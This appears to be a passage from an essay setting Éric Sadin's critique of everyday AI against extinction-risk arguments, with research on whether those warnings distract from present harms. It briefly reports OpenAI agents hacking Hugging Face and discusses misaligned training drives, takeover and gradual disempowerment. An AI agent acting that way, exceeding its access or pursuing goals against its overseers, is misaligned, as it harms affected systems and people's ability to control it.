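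Sadin is right that an account with only one villain can't explain why people like these products. But his four partners have very unequal shares in the decision. The arboretum worker belongs to the fourth group whenever he uses a chatbot at home, but the third group took his signs away from him. Sadin's demand for consistency makes no allowance for this. According to the headline of his Perfil interview, he says nobody can be an anti-capitalist, or refuse to fly, and then use ChatGPT or Claude, Anthropic's rival system. A novelist can reasonably be held to that standard, but it is a lot to ask of an employee whose manager has already chosen the software.

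### From a ban to a writers' pact

In *Eric Sadin*, Sadin agreed with Verdú (2026) that generative AI should have been banned, "From the beginning." In 2024 he told Sarchman that he had called for prohibition in December 2022, when others were asking for a moratorium, although the best-known call for a pause came in March 2023. In the book he criticises politicians and the public for never demanding a ban. He would have expected people to exercise *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for sound practical judgement, before taking up something so dangerous.

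A ban on that scale would also remove the tutor that explains algebra and the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture, and Sadin would have to argue that the loss is worth it. A government would also have to enforce the ban, and he doesn't trust governments to regulate AI. One chapter of the book is about "the great illusion of regulation", and he described lawmakers to Sarchman as technocrats with folders, lobbies and bills who have lost touch with reality. He preferred the example of Hollywood's screenwriters, who went on strike in 2023 without waiting for legislators and won contractual limits on how studios may use AI.

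He tried to extend that approach in Paris on 10 February 2025, with a counter-summit at the Théâtre de la Concorde, near the Grand Palais, where the French presidency was hosting heads of state and technology executives at an AI summit. Sadin devised the event, titled "For a humanism of our time", and organised it with the National Union of Journalists, according to Intersyndicale artistes-auteur·ices' *Nous soutenons le contre-sommet de l’IA* (2025), a statement of support from artists' and authors' unions. Nouvel Hay's *Un contre sommet de l’IA* (2025) announced about twenty speakers, including teachers, translators, dubbing actors and makers of animated films, who would describe how AI was already affecting their daily work. Such testimony can show what happens to particular people but not how common their experience is, since the organisers chose speakers who had something to report.

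Sadin told Libération that the event drew a crowd but the excitement then collapsed like a soufflé. He therefore ended the book with a practical guide to seven kinds of action and seven demands that he treats as non-negotiable. He gave people "two or three years" to insist on a say in their own affairs before automation became too entrenched to undo. Counted from October 2025, that period ends between late 2027 and late 2028.

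Critics doubt whether the book leaves people any reason to act. Besonías finds Sadin's view of AI Manichean and paralysing, and argues that people who believe an outcome is inevitable complain, become frightened and do nothing. Navarro, who admires the book, suspects that Sadin no longer really believes in his own demands. He also thinks Sadin idealises a "humanist" past, and notes that old French schools trained children in obedience and patriotism as well as in critical thought. Against the charge of fatalism, Sadin told Sarchman that the most important thing is to oppose the idea that nothing can be done. But this is hard to reconcile with his view that lost faculties almost never return. If he is right, the two or three years are for saving the faculties people still have, and he should explain how pupils who have already stopped writing might start again.

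His latest proposal is much narrower than a ban. At the Guadalajara book fair in Mexico in late 2026, he called on writers, publishers and translators to protect human authorship, which he thinks could disappear by the early 2030s. Diario Jornada's *Éric Sadin advierte que la IA amenaza a los escritores* (2026) lists four measures. Publishers would invest jointly in software that detects machine-written text, use their contracts to forbid writing with AI, certify that books are of human origin, and extend these guarantees to translations. Authors could still use AI for research.

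Most of this could work without new laws, because publishers already decide what goes into their contracts. The detection software is the awkward part, because a publisher that relied on it would be letting a machine decide whether a person had told the truth. Sadin attacked that kind of authority in 2018. A writer wrongly accused by the software would be in much the same position as his job applicant with the penguin.

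## Extinction warnings from 2023 to 2026, and whether they distract from AI's present power

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for the moratorium that Sadin contrasted with his own call for a ban. It asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Musk, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and thousands of others signed the letter. The French philosopher Gaspard Koenig wrote that the signatories mainly feared an AI with a form of consciousness that would let it break free of its creators. But Bostrom's argument doesn't require consciousness, and the letter also raised questions close to Sadin's, including whether to let machines flood people with propaganda and whether to automate away all jobs,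 "including the fulfilling ones".

No major laboratory paused, and in July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. Earlier, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, so the warning now came from the people building the most advanced systems.

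### Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and Coxon's resignation

Yudkowsky had refused to sign the March letter because he thought a pause was far too little. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) draw on it alongside Good and Bostrom in tracing a path from current AI to machines far beyond human intelligence. The book's argument differs from Bostrom's paperclip story, in which programmers specify the wrong goal. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody writes goals into a modern AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and they can't tell from the numbers what it will pursue in a new situation. The book compares this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners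 that supply none.

This version assumes only that the drives a machine acquires in training differ from the intended ones in some way that matters once the machine is powerful. It no longer depends on Bostrom's claim that simple goals are easier to build. The assumption is plausible, but an analogy with evolution can't support the near-certainty that the title expresses. Unlike evolution, engineers can find a fault in a system and train it again, and they start from human writing. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that repairs that work on weak systems may fail on the first one strong enough to take over, and that nobody would get a second attempt. Much of the disagreement is about whether lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones.

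On 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on AI training for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic. According to *L'appel d'un ingénieur pour ralentir le développement de l'IA* (Saillofest, 2026), he wrote that neither company acts responsibly and that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The article also cites one of Anthropic's leading engineers, who put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the next few years at more than 10 per cent. This figure is an insider's judgement rather than a calculation, and outsiders cannot check it.

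### Sadin on superintelligence

Sadin had rejected this kind of warning years before. In the extract from his 2016 book on Silicon Valley published in Nueva Sociedad, he recalls the scientists and industrialists who worried in 2014 that AI might exterminate the human race. He calls this a fantasy because it gives technology instincts and turns it into a jealous rival consumed by destructive violence. He fears instead that Silicon Valley will eradicate the "human figure", meaning the person who acts and decides. People would go on living but hand over their powers, supposedly for their own good, to systems better at keeping the world in order.

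In 2020 Sadin complained to Kukso that recent dystopian films and series repeat the same clichés, such as the fear of being replaced and human submission to machines. He wanted a "science fiction of the everyday" about how AI systems change business, medicine, justice and schools.

Sadin makes his most scornful remark in the interview with Verdú. When Verdú contrasts Skynet, the military AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, with people's surrender to their own laziness, Sadin interjects, in cruder words, that the Skynet idea is adolescent. Verdú's contrast fits Sadin's views. The article came out on 1 October 2026, three weeks after Coxon resigned, but its photograph of Sadin at home dates from 26 March, so there is no reason to read the remark as a reply to Coxon.

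Sadin doesn't name Bostrom in any of these passages, and he doesn't answer him either, since Bostrom's machine needs no jealousy or hatred.

Sadin also predicts a catastrophe. He told Verdú that he couldn't understand how, in the days after ChatGPT's release, nobody saw the "civilizational catastrophe" coming. He told Perfil that his latest book opens with a line from the novelist Louis-Ferdinand Céline, whose narrator says he saw the catastrophe coming. In a passage that À contretemps quotes, he prints "total power" in capital letters and calls it an "omniscient force". A reader who saw only these lines might well take him for an existential-risk writer.

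It is therefore natural to infer that Sadin thinks talk of future AI catastrophe distracts from the power AI exerts now, but he doesn't say so in these remarks. He says that the extinction story is false and that something else is happening, but not that the story has drawn attention away from it or that technology companies spread the story for that purpose. He comes closest when he tells Kukso that the critical side of dystopian series is a façade and serves the machinery it supposedly denounces, but he is criticizing Netflix there. His 2025 book has a chapter on the "fundamentalism" of AI and its five pillars, but the chapter's title doesn't show that he counts extinction warnings among them. In 2020 he attacked the opposite kind of talk, promises that AI would bring a brilliant economic future.

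Others say outright that extinction warnings distract from AI's present power. They may mean that the warnings divert public attention, that they steer policy, or that they serve the AI companies. Each of these claims could be true or false regardless of the others.

### Public attention

In 2023 the editors of the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to their editorial. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that vivid stories by writers like Bostrom make superintelligence easy to talk about, which might divert attention from other risks, but don't make it the greatest risk.

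The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential threats, another about its present harms and another about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the writing style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they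 would matter.

The headlines about existential threats worked as warnings, raising people's rating of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The rating of AI's capability to cause present harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, rose by 0.18 in the first experiment and showed no reliable change in the third. It should have fallen if the headlines were also distracting people from those harms.

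The second experiment produced one contrary result: people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The third and largest experiment found no such drop, so chance is the more likely explanation. In every group of that experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

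This is good evidence that a frightening headline doesn't make people dismiss other dangers. It is weaker evidence about attention, because a person can give two dangers high ratings, but an hour of news spent on superintelligence can't also be spent on software used in hiring. Participants also saw the headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the worry is about years of coverage. The experiments also didn't measure Sadin's main concern, the loss of people's own judgement.

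Existential-risk writers have cited the result. A post on their forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, argues that people who take one danger of AI seriously are usually more willing to take others seriously. It also notes that Hoes had called the extinction scenario "sci-fi doom", so any bias she had would have favoured the opposite finding.

Extinction warnings may also fail to hold much attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) conclude that campaigns built on them have not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't see how the story involves them. Concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Mudd's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* (2026) draws an explanation from the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote after Hiroshima that people can now produce far more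 than they can imagine. A photographer can record the destruction of a city, but nobody can picture the end of humanity. If so, the warnings do little to distract people from AI's present power. Sadin faces a similar difficulty, because it is hard to alarm people about a loss they experience as convenience.

### Policy and company interests

NVO's *Pourquoi l'IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026) claims that belief in an AI apocalypse lets technology giants direct democratic debate and influence how governments regulate them. The warnings did reach governments. *Big bang, low bar* records that the subject came up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before Britain held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

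Governments did not necessarily neglect present harms as a result. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over its handling of personal data, although Koenig observed that year that the ban seemed to deliver what the letter called for. The authority lifted the ban about a month later, after OpenAI made changes. European Union lawmakers, at least, addressed both present harms and the risks of advanced AI. Their AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for software used in hiring and lending as well as for the most powerful general models.

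The claim about policy is more convincing when it concerns whom governments listen to. A government that fears superintelligence has to consult the few companies that run the most advanced systems, because they have the expertise. If it worried instead about hiring software, it could learn a good deal from rejected applicants. Sadin presented this kind of testimony at his counter-summit in Paris.

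Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works at a French research institute, accuses AI companies of using the warnings for their own ends. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that their calls for regulation are "theater", because they know they will carry on and would like to control the rules themselves. Once a company has shareholders, he said, it could excuse a missed target by claiming to be saving humanity. He also criticized employees who resign with a warning, saying that they attract attention, feel virtuous and already have their stock options.

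Coxon had anticipated the charge that the fear is a marketing operation. In his announcement, he denies it and says that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears in the press to appear reasonable. People outside the companies share some of the worry. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher saw a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the companies' central project, so their warnings are unlikely to be marketing for it.

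Still, a sincere warning can be good for business. The best evidence is Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later started xAI within months of asking for a pause. People who believe that someone will build a dangerous machine have a reason to build it first and more carefully, and that belief has brought money and talent into the race. The warnings have helped the industry in this way, whether or not anyone intended it, but that doesn't settle whether they are true.

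Jordan thinks they are not. He considers superintelligence a science-fiction term and finds no step in the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's argument credible. As Jordan summarises it, Hinton expects to reproduce the brain in silicon, copy it at will and pool what the copies learn. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on copying the brain, and progress since the interview has made superintelligence harder to dismiss as science fiction. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 160 years old, found with the company's model Claude. Two days later, according to Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?*, Musk declared that the world was entering the singularity, the point at which technological progress runs out of control. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, replied that current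 systems still can't do practical things that any child learns. A machine that excels at mathematics but not at those tasks isn't yet a superintelligence, but it makes one much easier to imagine.

Jordan and Sadin both scoff at superintelligence but disagree about nearly everything else. Jordan welcomes companies' growing use of AI, and says that an assistant that manages someone's shopping and calendar is "not all that important in people's lives". Sadin thinks it matters a great deal, because it takes over small decisions people used to make for themselves.

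### What each side leaves out

Mocking Skynet is not a sufficient answer to the danger, because AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, can do harm without hating people. This happened in the summer of 2026, when agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Jordan blames bad engineering. He told Cerf that OpenAI had let the agents do anything and had encouraged the behaviour, and he ridiculed the idea that they were self-aware.

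If he is right about the encouragement, the case is poor evidence that agents rebel on their own. But it doesn't support Sadin either. Bostrom's argument requires only a capable system that takes harmful steps towards some goal, and a company careless enough to allow it. Sadin's account of AI as an obedient servant that makes people lazy doesn't explain such a case. Sadin could take seriously the risk that these systems sometimes slip out of control and still hold that they damage people when they work as intended.

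Existential-risk writers ask how to make a powerful machine do what people want, but say much less about which people. A laboratory could solve that problem completely and still leave one company advising a billion people, with their consent, on what to read, buy and believe. Some writers have begun to consider who would control such machines. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and colleagues, describes how a small group could use obedient AI to seize a state. But a coup takes power against people's will, whereas Sadin asks what happens when people don't object and have relied on a system for so long that they could no longer manage without it.

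The two accounts come closest in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future without a takeover. In their account, institutions serve people because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people some leverage. As AI supplies more of the labour, that leverage shrinks, and any company or state that keeps people involved for the people's own sake is at a competitive disadvantage. These changes reinforce one another. For example, a government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens who want to restrain those companies. Because the loss of control could become permanent, it counts as an existential risk.

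This is very close to what Sadin calls anhumanity. L'échappée likewise says the 2025 book is about an automation of the world that nobody chose democratically. Sadin mostly blames comfort, whereas Kulveit and colleagues blame competition. The council worker who lost his arboretum signs to AI fits their account better than Sadin's. Sadin's account better explains why so few people resist early, when resisting would still be easy. He would also object to a future in which people kept their votes and incomes but no longer wrote, judged or made anything. That future would trouble Kulveit and colleagues less, because their concern is influence.

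Their argument assumes that AI can replace most human work, which the employment figures of 2026 do not yet show, and that voters won't use their remaining leverage in time.

### Two kinds of prohibition

Both sides now call for bans, though Sadin would have banned generative AI itself, not only superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty against building superintelligence, with monitoring of the specialised chips needed for training and, as a last resort, military force against data centres used in breach of the treaty. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a broader appeal to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be made safely and the public strongly supports it.

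Even the deadlines Coxon and Sadin give are similar. Coxon's warning concerns the years up to 2030, and the two or three years Sadin gives for action end before then. Nature's editors could still treat extinction as distant when they spoke of tomorrow's doomsday.

A limit on training new systems would leave people free to go on using ChatGPT, so it would not help pupils who have stopped writing. Banning ChatGPT would cut off much of the money that pays for more powerful systems, but a state or a rich company could still build one in private. Sadin's other remedies are refusal, testimony and contracts. He told Carmona (2020) that people should become more active the more others count on them to give up their power to act. These remedies can protect a translator's job, but only governments could stop a laboratory that has the chips and the money, and Sadin has little faith in governments.
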